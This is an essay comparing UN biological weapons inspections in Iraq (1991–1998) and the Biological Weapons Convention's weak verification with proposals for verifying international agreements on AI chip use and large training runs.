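# Lessons from Biological Weapons Inspections for Verifying Agreements on AI Computing and Model Training

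## Background: checking promises about technology with civilian uses

Governments that agree to limit a dangerous technology usually want verification, which means judging from evidence whether the other parties are keeping the agreement. Gathering that evidence is called monitoring. Both are hardest with dual-use technology, which has permitted and forbidden uses, because a violation can look like permitted work. Biology is the standard example. UN inspectors searched Iraq for biological weapons between 1991 and 2003, and from 1995 to 2001 diplomats tried and failed to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the treaty that bans such weapons. Researchers now propose to verify how states use the specialised chips on which companies train artificial intelligence (AI). Those chips also have many lawful uses.

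### Correctness and completeness

Most verification systems start from a declaration, a state's own account of its relevant sites, equipment and activities. An inspector then has to check whether the declared facts are true (correctness) and whether the state has left anything out (completeness). The terms come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants. The IAEA (2013) says it must check correctness for assurance that nobody has diverted declared nuclear material, and completeness for assurance that no undeclared nuclear activities exist.

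It is easier to verify that a state's list is correct than that it is complete, because inspectors can check each item on the list. Those checks reveal nothing about a building the list omits, and a concealing state, one that breaks its obligations and works to hide it, would put the forbidden work there. In 1991 the IAEA uncovered a covert nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, and in 1995 its governing board reaffirmed that inspectors should verify completeness as well as correctness, according to a timeline from the US Department of Energy (2021).

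Verifying completeness also depends heavily on the inspected state's help. An article in the IAEA's bulletin contrasts South Africa, whose officials cooperated through a long, difficult but successful process, with North Korea, whose cooperation eroded as soon as problems surfaced. In North Korea, the agency could draw no conclusion about completeness.

On-site inspectors are good at checking whether declarations are correct, because they can compare stocks with records and talk to staff. They can also look in places no declaration covers during a challenge inspection, which one state requests at short notice against a suspect site in another. Continuous monitoring uses cameras, seals, sensors and tags on equipment to cover the time between visits. National technical means are a state's own satellites and other sensors, which it can use without the other state's consent. As the microbiologist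 and former UN inspector Yang Ruifu notes in *Biological Inspections in Iraq*, arms control treaties made wide use of on-site inspection only from the late 1980s, when governments decided that national technical means were not enough. Satellites reveal little of what happens inside buildings, so human sources such as defectors, whistleblowers and interviewed employees often matter more there.

None of these methods removes all doubt, so governments have to decide how much they can accept. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes the talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but both figures were political judgements about how much uncertainty to tolerate, rather than results from seismology. The treaty that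 the two governments signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

### What the BWC bans

The BWC opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It now has 189 states parties, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the UN's disarmament office. Under Article I, parties promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventive, protective or other peaceful purposes. They also give up weapons and equipment designed to use such agents for hostile ends. The article does not list forbidden organisms or machines.

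This wording still works well because it covers organisms that were unknown in 1972, but it makes an inspector's job harder. The same vial is lawful in a laboratory that tests vaccines and unlawful in one that is preparing a weapon, so an inspector who finds it still has to judge its purpose. Often the best physical evidence of purpose is a larger quantity of material than any peaceful use could explain.

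The BWC has no inspectors to make that judgement. Under Article V the parties consult each other about problems, and under Article VI a party that suspects a breach may ask the UN Security Council to investigate. For decades no party did, which Yang attributes partly to the expectation that one of the Council's five permanent members would veto any investigation. Arms Control Today reported that Russia made the first request in November 2022. Russia alleged prohibited work by the United States and Ukraine in Ukrainian laboratories. Only China joined Russia in voting for a commission of inquiry, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint Concerning Non-Compliance of Biological Weapons* (2022). The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

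Several of the abstaining delegates said that Russia had brought no credible evidence, so the episode is a poor test of how the Council would treat a well-founded complaint. But it shows that the arrangement is weak, because the accuser drafted the resolution and one of the accused states could vote on it and, if necessary, veto it. The treaty also does not specify how to conduct an investigation. The parties are still arguing about these problems. Compliance and verification is one of seven subjects before a BWC working group. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), the group ended its August session with only five negotiating days left before it had to report to a review conference in 2027.

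### Chips, compute and the reference agreement

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. Thousands of chips work together, often for months, and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Compute is the amount of computing work, counted in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H100, the AI chip that analysts use as a yardstick, performs about 10^15 FLOP per second at peak, and a chip with twice that capacity counts as two H100-equivalents. Suppose that 10,000 H100s run for 100 days at 40 per cent of their peak rate. Over those 8.64 million seconds they perform

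10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

A tenth as many chips could do the same work in 1,000 days, so a developer willing to wait that long needs a smaller building. The chips are bulky and use a lot of power, but the weights are a file that anyone with access can copy onto a few disks. Once the run has finished, the developer uses the chips for other work, and the weights, which are now what matters, are much harder to trace.

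*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the monitoring of large-scale compute into two tasks, much as nuclear inspectors divide theirs. The verifier must establish that declared uses are what the state claims and comply with the rules, and that no undeclared uses exist. Undeclared uses could occur in a known data centre or on chips unknown to the verifier, either in a hidden data centre or scattered in many small groups.

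Daley, a professor and chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, describes a hypothetical reference agreement in which the United States and China must declare in advance any training run above a compute threshold on chips that the agreement covers. Daley does not specify the threshold. Neither country may carry out such a run unless it is declared and monitored. National law would require AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly governed secretariat would compare narrow reports of chip use with chip inventories and other evidence. If something looked wrong, it could request managed access, which is inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to compliance. The two countries would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

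The agreement would give each side warning of what the other is building, without capping anyone's AI. Daley thinks this warning is worth having if both sides expect development to continue, neither expects a small lead to turn into a lasting monopoly, and the harm from an emergency scramble to catch up outweighs the benefit of hiding. If a large lead would be decisive, the country in front has little reason to sign. The two-party form is a simplification, since a real agreement would also have to cover chips and cloud services hosted in other countries. Compute is also an imperfect measure of what a model can do, because better algorithms get more out of the same FLOP, and a model can gain abilities from extra computation at the time of use, without a new training run.

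### Why honest states refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that even a state with nothing to hide often does not welcome inspection, because access that reassures one side also makes the other more vulnerable. Inspectors who confirm that a military base holds no banned weapons also learn how to attack the base.

The argument rests on a model of two states. One of them may secretly arm. The other watches, and can respond with sanctions, an arms build-up of its own or war. A deal spares both of them that contest, and the saving, S, is the most that the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance. In each period an attempt to cheat costs k and succeeds with probability λ. Success is worth G more than punishment. If the attempt fails, the watcher detects it with probability τ. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, the first state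 has no reason to cheat as long as

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

The left side is the reward that cheating puts at risk. The cheater loses it if the attempt succeeds, because the new weapon then becomes known, or if the attempt fails and the watcher notices. The right side is the expected gain from cheating. In an invented example with S = 10, G = 50, k = 1 and a one-in-ten chance of success, the watcher must catch at least a third of failed attempts. If faster cheating doubles the chance of success and the other values stay the same, the watcher must catch at least seven in eight.

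Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. If states can meet it with their own satellites and spies, they do not need inspectors. If they cannot, the inspected state has to reveal more, and a second condition, the security requirement, limits how much. Monitoring must not reveal so much that the other side would gain more by attacking or racing ahead than by honouring the deal. An agreement is possible only if the minimum is below this limit. Without the limit, some deal would always be workable, however great the temptation to cheat, because enough inspectors could make detection certain. Mistrust alone therefore does not explain why states fail to agree.

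The historical cases fit this reasonably well. In the 1920s and 1930s the great powers limited battleships, which take years to build in plain view, and the treaties included no inspections. They failed to limit armies and air forces, where inspections would have been necessary. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen. Coe and Vaynman interpret Iraq's obstruction of UN inspectors the same way. The most encouraging case is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The final arrangement included a sensor at a missile factory that could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles.

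Two of the model's assumptions fit AI poorly. The first is that successful arming becomes known at once, because a newly armed state wants the leverage. A state could instead train a model secretly and use it quietly for a long time. The second is that the monitoring side never gets a false alarm, though false alarms are a constant problem with dual-use technology. Coe and Vaynman accept that frequent false alarms would make deals harder to sustain.

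They suggest three things that ease the trade-off: a third party that inspects and reports only whether a state is complying, better sensors that work from outside, and more open societies. A third party works only if both sides trust it. Daley doubts that better sensors would only help. Software that can spot a forbidden training run in harmless-looking data can also reveal, from the same data, how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing is. A state that fears this will hand over less data, and the other side will then ask for more access.

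### Missile silos, fermenters and data centres

The trade-off is much harsher for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, trace the difference to two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on physical appearance, on whether both uses develop along the same path, on patterns of deployment and on how fast one use can be converted to the other. Monitoring has to be closer when the two uses are hard to distinguish. Integration is how widely a technology is used in the armed forces and the economy. When a technology is highly integrated, inspectors see more that has nothing to do with the agreement.

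| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles in silos: few obstacles | Warships, aircraft: states rely on their own intelligence or on restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: close inspection is necessary, and states can tolerate it | Biotechnology, cyber weapons: agreements rarely work |

Limits on missiles were hard to verify at first. When the superpowers discussed a freeze in 1964, the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for its space programme and its nuclear forces. The Americans wanted inspections, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in hardened silos, while the space rockets were larger and still launched from well-known pads. The two governments then agreed on limits without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the change. Vaynman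 and Volpe give more weight to the fact that the two kinds of rocket had become easier to tell apart. Both explanations may be right, but the second is more useful in practice, because it means that states can sometimes make a technology verifiable by the way they build and deploy it.

Biotechnology has moved little in that direction. As Daley puts it, a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. The plant around it may also contain commercial processes that its owner has good reason to protect. Inspectors must look closely to learn anything, and doing so exposes trade secrets. Daley does not think this alone explains why the BWC still has no standing verification system. Disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls also hindered the negotiations, and the nature of the technology made those disputes harder to settle.

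Data centres for advanced AI fall between the two. A cluster of thousands of chips is an industrial installation with a large power supply, cooling and networks, and its chips come from a concentrated supply chain. In those respects it resembles a silo. But the same cluster may serve scientific research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, sometimes in the same week, and these uses look the same from outside. Vaynman and Volpe expect controls on military AI to fail because military and civilian systems differ only in code that no state will want to show. However, they are discussing AI software, while the reference agreement covers something more tangible. It applies to every training run above the threshold, civilian or military, so a monitor does not have to judge purpose, as it would under Article I of the BWC.

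That helps with distinguishability but much less with integration. The monitor still has to tell a large training run from months of answering customers' queries on the same chips, and add up work that a developer may have split. Daley expects that the monitor might therefore want to know how many chips there are, how they are connected, how busy they are, what passes between them and what the workload is. The same information would reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, which sites support national security work, and how a leading AI company organises its most valuable process.

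## Iraq, 1991 to 1995: how inspectors exposed a hidden programme

In April 1991, a few weeks after a US-led coalition had driven Iraq's army out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council set the terms of the ceasefire in Resolution 687. Iraq had to accept the destruction, under international supervision, of its biological and chemical weapons, its stocks of agents and the facilities that developed or made them. It had 15 days to declare the location, amount and type of all of these. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would inspect the declared sites and any others it chose, according to *UNSCOM and the Iraqi Biological Weapons Program*, a collection of UNSCOM texts from the Federation of American Scientists. Inspectors could therefore check from the start whether Iraq's declaration was complete as well as correct. Having lost the war, Iraq had to grant roughly the access that American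 negotiators in the 1980s missile talks had decided they could not give Soviet inspectors.

Iraq also had a strong reason to satisfy UNSCOM. Under paragraph 22 of the resolution, the ban on buying Iraqi goods, including oil, would end only when the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed. Tariq Aziz, Iraq's deputy prime minister, told UNSCOM's chairman in 1995 that Iraq was cooperating only to get the sanctions lifted, according to UNSCOM's *Ninth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (1995).

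Other governments supplied most of what the inspectors needed. The United States lent a high-altitude U-2 reconnaissance aircraft, Germany lent transport planes and helicopters, and many states lent experts. UNSCOM's *Tenth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (1995) puts the commission's cash spending at $20 million to $25 million a year, about a third of the estimated true cost. The whole operation, which also covered chemical weapons and missiles, therefore cost about $60 million to $75 million a year.

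### Sites that the bombing missed

Foreign governments knew little about the biological programme when the war began. Al Hakam, Iraq's main factory for biological agents, stood about 60 km south-west of Baghdad, its buildings spread over some 24 square kilometres of desert. It had an ordinary fence and guard posts and looked harmless, so coalition aircraft did not bomb it, according to an article from the Middle East Policy Council. The bombing also missed Al Daura, a foot-and-mouth vaccine plant. Iraq had taken it over in 1990 and produced botulinum toxin there until mid-January 1991.

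The programme stayed hidden partly because it was small. The *Compendium*, a history by UNMOVIC, which replaced UNSCOM in 1999, estimates that it probably cost tens of millions of dollars, while the chemical and missile programmes each cost hundreds of millions. It was also the most covert of the three. The independent analyst Amy Smithson, in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (2025), estimates that about 500 people worked on it and notes that very little about such facilities is visible from outside.

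Iraq equipped Al Hakam in a way that made it even harder to notice. Iraqi officials eventually told inspectors that they had moved in fermenters from a veterinary laboratory and a former animal-feed plant. They had also ordered a larger fermenter from abroad, but never obtained an export licence for it (UNSCOM, *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation*, October 1995). A government that monitored only the trade in large fermenters would have seen the failed order but would not have detected the factory.

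### Denials, cover stories and a threat of execution

Western newspapers had named a different site, Salman Pak, as the centre of Iraq's biological weapons research. Iraq at first told UNSCOM that the laboratory there tested food and drink. When the first biological inspection team arrived in August 1991, Iraqi officials admitted to a small military research programme that had run from 1986 to 1990. They handed over a list of pathogens and 75 ampoules of seed cultures, according to Smithson.

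The inspectors doubted that this was everything. A report from 1991, quoted in the chronology CBW Events, records their unanimous view that the programme "logically would have included a planned development and production component" at a site they might not yet have identified. They were right, but they had inferred this from how weapons programmes usually work, and they could not work out from that where to look.

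Iraq's leaders had meanwhile organised a cover-up. In April 1991, as Smithson recounts, Saddam Hussein approved a plan to present Al Hakam as a civilian plant for making biopesticide and single-cell protein, an animal feed made from microbes. He also ordered that the weapons and bulk agent be destroyed before inspectors arrived. Hussein Kamel, his son-in-law and the head of Iraq's military industries, took charge of hiding documents and equipment. Late that summer Rihab Taha, who ran the biological research, made the scientists at Salman Pak and Al Hakam sign a paper accepting that they would face execution if they revealed what the programme had achieved.

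The secret destruction broke Resolution 687, which required international supervision. If Iraq's later account is right, the filled weapons were gone by the summer of 1991, so inspectors had to reconstruct a past programme from the remaining traces. Iraq still had the factory, staff and knowledge it would need to start again.

For almost four years Iraq maintained that it had run only a small research effort. Its formal declaration of March 1995 still described ten people who had worked at a single site and written ten papers. Nasir Hindawi, a microbiologist who in the early 1980s had urged the government to develop biological weapons, later told CNN that he had been instructed to call Al Hakam peaceful. The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* quotes his account, in which he also said that "the inspectors were not fooled".

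### The review of autumn 1994

In autumn 1994 UNSCOM reviewed everything it had collected from inspections, from other governments and from technical talks with Iraq. It tried to draw up a material balance for equipment and for growth media, the nutrients used to grow bacteria. A material balance compares what a state acquired with what it has used, destroyed or still holds, to show whether anything is unaccounted for. According to UNSCOM's own later history, which FAS reproduces, the review strengthened the suspicion that Al Hakam was a weapons factory and that other sites had taken part in the programme.

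UNSCOM then stopped waiting for Iraq to supply a usable declaration. From December 1994 a team based in Baghdad, supported by visiting specialists, audited ten sites where Iraq's statements differed most from earlier inspection findings. Inspectors went through the records of organisations that imported and maintained biological equipment, and interviewed more than 50 Iraqis. The audits took so many people that UNSCOM could do them at only a few sites. In February 1995 UNSCOM confronted Iraq with its conclusions, and Iraq denied any biological weapons activity.

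### The growth-media balance

The clearest part of UNSCOM's case was simple arithmetic, set out in the April edition of UNSCOM's *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995). In 1988 an Iraqi purchasing agency, the Technical and Scientific Materials Import Division, had imported nearly 39 tonnes of growth media. Inspectors found about 22 tonnes still in storage. That left

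39 tonnes imported − 22 tonnes found = 17 tonnes missing.

Growth media are a typical dual-use material because every hospital laboratory uses them to identify infections. Iraq said the agency had bought them for the Ministry of Health, so the inspectors asked whether hospitals could have needed such a purchase.

Iraq's hospitals could not have used 39 tonnes of growth media before the manufacturer's guarantee ran out. By Iraq's own figures, they consumed less than 200 kg a year in total, and the guarantee lasted only four or five years. In that time they could have used at most about one tonne, less than 3 per cent of the shipment.

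The agency had also bought only a few types of growth medium in bulk. These did not include the types hospitals use most, but they did suit the bacteria that Iraq's military researchers had admitted studying.

The packaging was equally hard to explain. A diagnostic test needs very little of the powder, which spoils quickly once opened, so suppliers normally sell it to hospitals in packs of 100 grams to 1 kg. Iraq's shipment came in drums of 25 to 100 kg, which make sense for a factory that empties them into large fermenters. Even the smallest drum held more than six weeks' supply for the entire country, and a single laboratory would have had to use it up before it spoiled.

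Iraqi officials replied that the order had been a one-off mistake. But UNSCOM had information about further purchases in 1989 and 1990, and found more large packages in Iraq. The Ministry of Health had also continued to buy small packs through its own import division. It once ordered a few kilograms of two products only months after the other agency had bought more than two tonnes of them, which it would not have needed to do if it already owned the two tonnes.

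The officials said that they had sent the missing 17 tonnes to provincial hospitals in 1989, and that rioters had destroyed them and all the paperwork in the unrest after the war. None had gone to regions without riots, such as Baghdad, where inspectors could have checked. Nobody had sent replacements to the hospitals that had supposedly lost their stock, although 22 tonnes were in storage. Iraq presented delivery documents, then admitted that officials had "recreated" them.

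Later accounts give different totals for Iraq's imports. Smithson mentions 39 tons in one passage and 40 in another. The Trench, which summarises a 2022 paper by the former inspector Gabriele Kraatz-Wadsack, gives 42 tonnes imported and 20 missing. Both The Trench and UNSCOM's reports put the stock that inspectors found at 22 tonnes, so the size of the gap depends on which imports an author counts. The 39-tonne figure covers one agency's purchases in 1988, as UNSCOM understood them in April 1995. Iraq later acknowledged importing more than 40 tonnes that year, and UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999) adds evidence of over 600 kg that Iraq had not declared. Kraatz-Wadsack's total covers all imports before 1991, so it probably includes purchases from 1989 and 1990. The shortfall in the case UNSCOM made at the time was therefore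 17 tonnes (39 minus 22), but the full shortfall was probably closer to 20.

Iraq could have used the missing media to grow bacteria or hidden them, and the shortfall alone could not show which. UNSCOM allowed for this uncertainty in April 1995, when it reported a "high risk" that Iraq had bought the materials, and used part of them, to produce agents for weapons. Import records would also have become less useful with time, because Iraqi scientists had trouble importing growth media in 1990 and then worked out how to make them from local ingredients.

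The inspectors' interpretation was nevertheless correct. After Iraq confessed, its officials explained that they had transferred the leftover media from Al Hakam to a Ministry of Health company in June 1991, just before the first biological inspection, so that the company could provide a cover story for what the weapons programme had consumed. Officials then drew up papers assigning the missing amount to hospitals in areas where there had been riots, because nobody could trace it there.

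### A feed plant with the wrong design

The balance suggested that somebody had grown bacteria on a large scale, and the design of Al Hakam suggested that it had happened there. Iraq called Al Hakam an animal feed plant, but UNSCOM found expensive features that a feed plant doesn't need. For example, the building that Iraq described as an animal house had fine filters on its incoming and outgoing air. Iraqi officials said the filters stopped animal diseases from spreading, a precaution that would have been unnecessary for feeding trials but would have made sense for experiments with infectious agents.

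A potential supplier said Iraq had ordered a similar system for a laboratory building at the same site. Iraq denied this, and when inspectors asked for the ventilation plan, officials said they had lost that page.

The site's history was just as odd. Iraq said it had intended to build one of the largest plants of its kind in the world, yet it could not produce any public announcement of the project. No foreign contractor or supplier had visited. Iraq had also falsified the certificate for an imported fermenter, naming another site and organisation as the user. UNSCOM thought the layout looked more like that of a military facility than a commercial one. Iraqi officials confirmed this later in 1995, when they said they had modelled Al Hakam on their main chemical weapons plant.

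Inspectors also produced evidence that Iraq had bought four machines for filling containers. Officials acknowledged the purchase and said the machines were for a previously undeclared biopesticide project at Salman Pak. They also said bombing had destroyed the machines, although Iraq had earlier stated that it moved all the equipment out of Salman Pak before the air war and lost none of it there. Iraq also denied trying to order particular strains of anthrax, even after the potential supplier had confirmed the attempt.

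Each of these facts could, on its own, have had an innocent explanation, such as a buyer's mistake, an over-designed building or lost drawings. The case became strong because Iraq needed a separate excuse for every item, and inspectors kept finding that the excuses contradicted suppliers' information or Iraq's own earlier statements.

### The admissions of July and August 1995

In spring 1995, just after routine monitoring of civilian sites had begun in full, Iraq tried to bargain. Aziz said Iraq would deal with the biological issue in late June if UNSCOM reported that the chemical and missile files were closed. When UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekéus, visited Baghdad at the end of May, Iraqi officials refused to meet the biologists who had come with him. On 20 June UNSCOM reported that most of the work on chemical weapons and missiles was complete, but that Iraq still had not accounted for its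 biological programme. New documents from other governments had strengthened UNSCOM's case.

Ekéus returned on 30 June. Aziz told him that the government had studied the report and found enough positive in it to address the biological issue. On 1 July 1995, Iraqi officials admitted in a short oral presentation that Iraq had run an offensive biological weapons programme and produced large quantities of two agents at Al Hakam. They denied putting either agent into weapons.

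Later that month a team of inspectors reviewed Iraq's draft of a new declaration. They noticed that its gaps all fell where the truth might reveal filled weapons or links to the armed forces. They also strongly suspected that officials had adjusted the production and consumption figures to hide the fact that growth media was missing. The team advised Iraq not to submit the document, but Iraq did so on 4 August and threatened to end all cooperation if the Security Council had not moved towards lifting sanctions by 31 August.

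On 7 August Hussein Kamel left Baghdad for Jordan, which gave him asylum. Within a week the Iraqi government had withdrawn its ultimatum, invited Ekéus back and blamed Kamel for hiding information from the inspectors and from his own colleagues. On 17 August it disowned the declaration that it had submitted 13 days earlier. Officials now said that Iraq had worked on more agents at more sites, including Al Daura, and had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads shortly before the war. (Iraq later reduced the number of bombs to 157.)

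Ekéus complained publicly on 20 August that he had still not received any documents to support any of this. Soon afterwards, an Iraqi general asked Ekéus, who was about to leave the country, to stop at a farm in Haidar that had belonged to Kamel. In a locked chicken house there, the inspectors found boxes holding well over half a million pages, along with microfiches, computer disks, videotapes and some weapon parts. Most of the papers concerned the nuclear programme.

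Iraq had claimed since 1991 that it had destroyed all such records. Its officials now said that Kamel had hidden them, and that the government had learned of them only the day before, from his girlfriend. A year later, according to UNSCOM's October 1996 report, they admitted inventing the girlfriend to protect the security services from further investigation. They also told UNSCOM that the boxes held only part of the hidden archive, and that somebody had burnt the rest at another farm a few days before the handover.

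### Did a defector expose the programme?

For biology, the dates in the table do not support the common account that inspectors searched in vain for four years until Kamel defected and revealed everything.

| | Before 7 August 1995 | After 7 August 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| **Production of agents** | UNSCOM had published its case in April, and Iraq had admitted production on 1 July | Iraq admitted to more agents |
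| **Sites** | Iraq had admitted production at Al Hakam, and UNSCOM suspected that others were involved | Iraq described the roles of Al Daura and other sites |
| **Filled weapons** | UNSCOM suspected them, and Iraq denied them | Iraq admitted to bombs and missile warheads |
| **Iraqi documents** | Iraq claimed to have destroyed them | The Haidar farm papers showed that this was false |

Iraq admitted producing biological agents five weeks before Kamel defected. UNSCOM wrote in December 1995 that the August disclosures confirmed what it had long believed from its own analysis and inspections. Its April and June reports had already set out most of the evidence on production, which supports this claim even though UNSCOM had an interest in making it.

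The inspectors knew less about the weapons. UNSCOM wrote in its 1996 history that it had concluded by early 1995 that Iraq had produced biological weapons, but in its April 1995 report it had described only a high risk that Iraq had produced agents for them. The inspectors suspected that Iraq had weapons and pressed it about them in July. But they had published no evidence of filled bombs or warheads, and they learned how many there were from Iraq in August.

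Iraq gave UNSCOM those numbers on 17 August, before Ekéus, on his way home, met Kamel in Jordan, so they did not come from Kamel's testimony. The government presumably expected Kamel to talk and decided to speak first. His departure made further lying look pointless, partly because the inspectors already knew enough to check whatever he told them.

The popular version is much closer to the truth for missiles and chemical weapons. In June 1995 Ekéus said that the open questions in those fields were no longer significant. In August and September Iraq admitted that it had secretly built missile engines and had made far more progress with VX, a nerve agent, than it had declared. It had claimed to have destroyed 89 missiles, when the true number was 83, to hide its engine production. UNSCOM acknowledged in its 1999 letter that Iraq had "very substantially misled" it during the first four years,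 and that UNSCOM's mistaken conclusions had generally come from accepting Iraq's declarations at face value. Without the defection, UNSCOM might have closed both files on the basis of false accounts. Its biologists avoided that mistake because they refused to accept a declaration that did not fit the evidence.

### Why it took four years

The inspectors suspected a hidden factory within months of starting work, but Iraq made its first admission only four years and three months after Resolution 687. The inspectors lacked evidence beyond Iraq's control, and they found much of it in foreign companies' information on orders and deliveries. UNSCOM had to request this information through the companies' governments. The replies were slow, and some were still arriving in June 1995.

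Supplier records were also the best way to get more information from Iraqi officials. As late as November 1995, UNSCOM complained that some officials denied knowing anything about a subject until inspectors showed that they already had the facts. The threat of execution had presumably made scientists even less willing to volunteer information. The interviews of 1994 and 1995 therefore probably produced few confessions. They were probably more useful for testing the official story, because dozens of people had to explain in detail how a plant worked, what it had bought and who had been in charge.

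Much of the remaining evidence depended on specialists who could tell what was physically plausible because they knew how hospitals buy growth media and what ventilation an animal-feed plant needs. Smithson gives most of the credit to the inspectors' persistence. She interviewed dozens of them, so her account may favour their view, but persistence does explain why they kept asking about purchases made in 1988 after Iraq had answered the same questions several times.

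Some of the delay may have been avoidable. UNSCOM first attempted a material balance in autumn 1994 and obtained an admission only about nine months later. It probably could not have drawn up the balance in 1991, when it had little information about imports, but it might not have needed to wait three years. By July 1995 Saddam Hussein was publicly threatening to end cooperation, and a slower investigation might have run out of time.

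## Iraq, 1994 to 1998: monitoring civilian laboratories and factories

While some inspectors investigated Iraq's past weapons programme, others had to make sure that a new one did not begin. The ceasefire terms allowed Iraq to keep its breweries, dairies, vaccine plants, hospitals and university laboratories. In October 1991 the Security Council approved a plan for monitoring such places, but Iraq refused to acknowledge it until 26 November 1993, so UNSCOM did not begin building the system in earnest until 1994. Biological monitoring had to cover the widest range of sites, because a small plant with simple equipment can produce biological agents.

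### From declarations to a baseline

Iraq sent its first declarations under the plan in January 1994. Between April and September, five main inspection missions checked them against what was at the sites. Inspectors visited more than 80 sites that year and listed their dual-use equipment, according to Yang. UNSCOM then wrote a protocol for each site, with maps, earlier findings and an assessment of how easy it would be to convert the site to weapons work. The protocol also set out how often to visit and whether cameras or sensors would help.

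This baseline allowed later teams to notice changes. Any errors in it also carried over into later inspections, as the United Nations warned in 1994. If the first team missed a fermenter, a later team would not notice if it was removed.

Iraq had to update its declarations every January and July. Some key sites also reported monthly on their staff, water and electricity use, stocks of microorganisms, deliveries and products. Inspectors could then ask why a plant declared idle was using so much power.

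UNSCOM's *Report of the Secretary-General on the activities of the Special Commission* (1996) reports 86 monitored biological sites. By January 1999 the list had more than 250, but Iraq was required to submit regular declarations for only 91 of them, so the 1996 and 1999 totals may not be counts of the same thing.

### Tags, visits and cameras

Inspectors attached tamper-evident, bar-coded labels to important equipment and recorded each item's origin, location and history of use. By January 1999 the biological database listed 1,334 tagged items, and Iraq had to give 30 days' notice before moving any of them.

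Eight to ten biological experts lived in Baghdad and checked the sites, mostly without warning. Governments usually lent them for three months. Across all weapons fields, UNSCOM had more than 200 long-term staff and brought in about 700 visiting experts a year, mostly for monitoring.

Surprise mattered because, as Yang notes, a plant can switch from forbidden production to civilian drugs within 48 hours. In the six months to October 1996 the resident biologists made just over 152 visits to the 86 sites, or about one visit per site every 100 days. Suppose that visits came at random at that rate, and that a factory made a forbidden product for 30 days. The chance of at least one visit during those 30 days would be

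1 − e^(−30/100) ≈ 0.26.

Over four such runs, the chance would rise to about 0.70. This figure is only illustrative, because UNSCOM visited the most capable sites more often and an inspector who arrived during a run might not recognise it. But it helps explain why UNSCOM expected detection to become more likely over time, and why a state that needs only one batch is much harder to catch than one that needs steady production.

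Iraq tried to predict the visits. UNSCOM reported in 1999 that Iraqi officials tracked its teams and seemed to have worked out when and where some inspections would take place. Distance also helped the Iraqis. Chemical inspectors, who worked from the same base in Baghdad, needed five to six hours to reach sites in the north and south.

Cameras did little to fill the gaps between visits. In October 1996 only three biological sites had cameras, about ten in all. A camera can show that a fermenter is running and who is operating it, but not what is growing inside. Cameras were more useful for monitoring missile production, because critical parts have to pass through particular machines. UNSCOM identified about 50 of these "check points" and kept most of them under continuous camera surveillance. Biological samples would have revealed more than cameras did, but the resident team did not take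 them routinely, because UNSCOM relied on other countries' laboratories and analysis was slow and expensive.

The monitoring system found many omissions in Iraq's declarations. In 1996 inspectors found an undeclared biological laboratory unit at Tuwaitha and undeclared equipment elsewhere, and tags disappeared from two machines within a short time. In 1999 UNSCOM wrote that its biologists were still finding equipment and whole sites that Iraq should have declared. Some reports from Iraq's monitoring directorate also differed from the originals kept at the sites. UNSCOM called the undeclared equipment a sign of "at least negligence", but none of these findings was evidence of new weapons work.

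### Reporting imports from both ends

On 27 March 1996, the Security Council adopted Resolution 1051, which replaced UNSCOM's slow requests for supplier records with routine reports. Iraq had to report imports of listed dual-use items, and the exporting country's government had to report the same sales separately. The requirement for exporting governments took effect on 1 October 1996.

A joint UNSCOM and IAEA unit in New York received both sets of reports. Inspectors in Iraq followed the goods to their final user, and the resident teams then added the goods to their monitoring. Inspectors had the right to destroy any unreported item that Iraq could not explain. To buy something secretly, Iraq therefore needed either a supplier who would also stay silent or a route that hid the real buyer.

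UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* calls the mechanism very successful, but the mechanism was never tested on normal trade because sanctions were still in force. Most of the imports it handled were humanitarian supplies, and UNSCOM expected a much heavier workload if the sanctions ended. Some governments also found the lists of reportable items hard to interpret.

### Three months with one inspection team

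Yang served on the sixteenth of UNSCOM's 17 biological monitoring groups. The group worked in Iraq from 15 June to 14 September 1998 and was one of more than 70 biological missions. Many inspectors were leading specialists with no inspection experience, and newcomers received about a week of training. Before each visit, the team discussed what it expected to find and divided up the work. Some inspectors read documents, some interviewed staff, and Yang usually checked equipment and collections of bacteria.

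Cooperation depended on the type of site. University scientists opened their laboratories and discussed their research, but factory owners complained that inspectors were interrupting the production of milk and fruit juice. The tensest visits were to sites that Iraq called sensitive. Almost 100 inspectors spent a full day at Iraqi air force headquarters, where Iraq had sent extra security staff.

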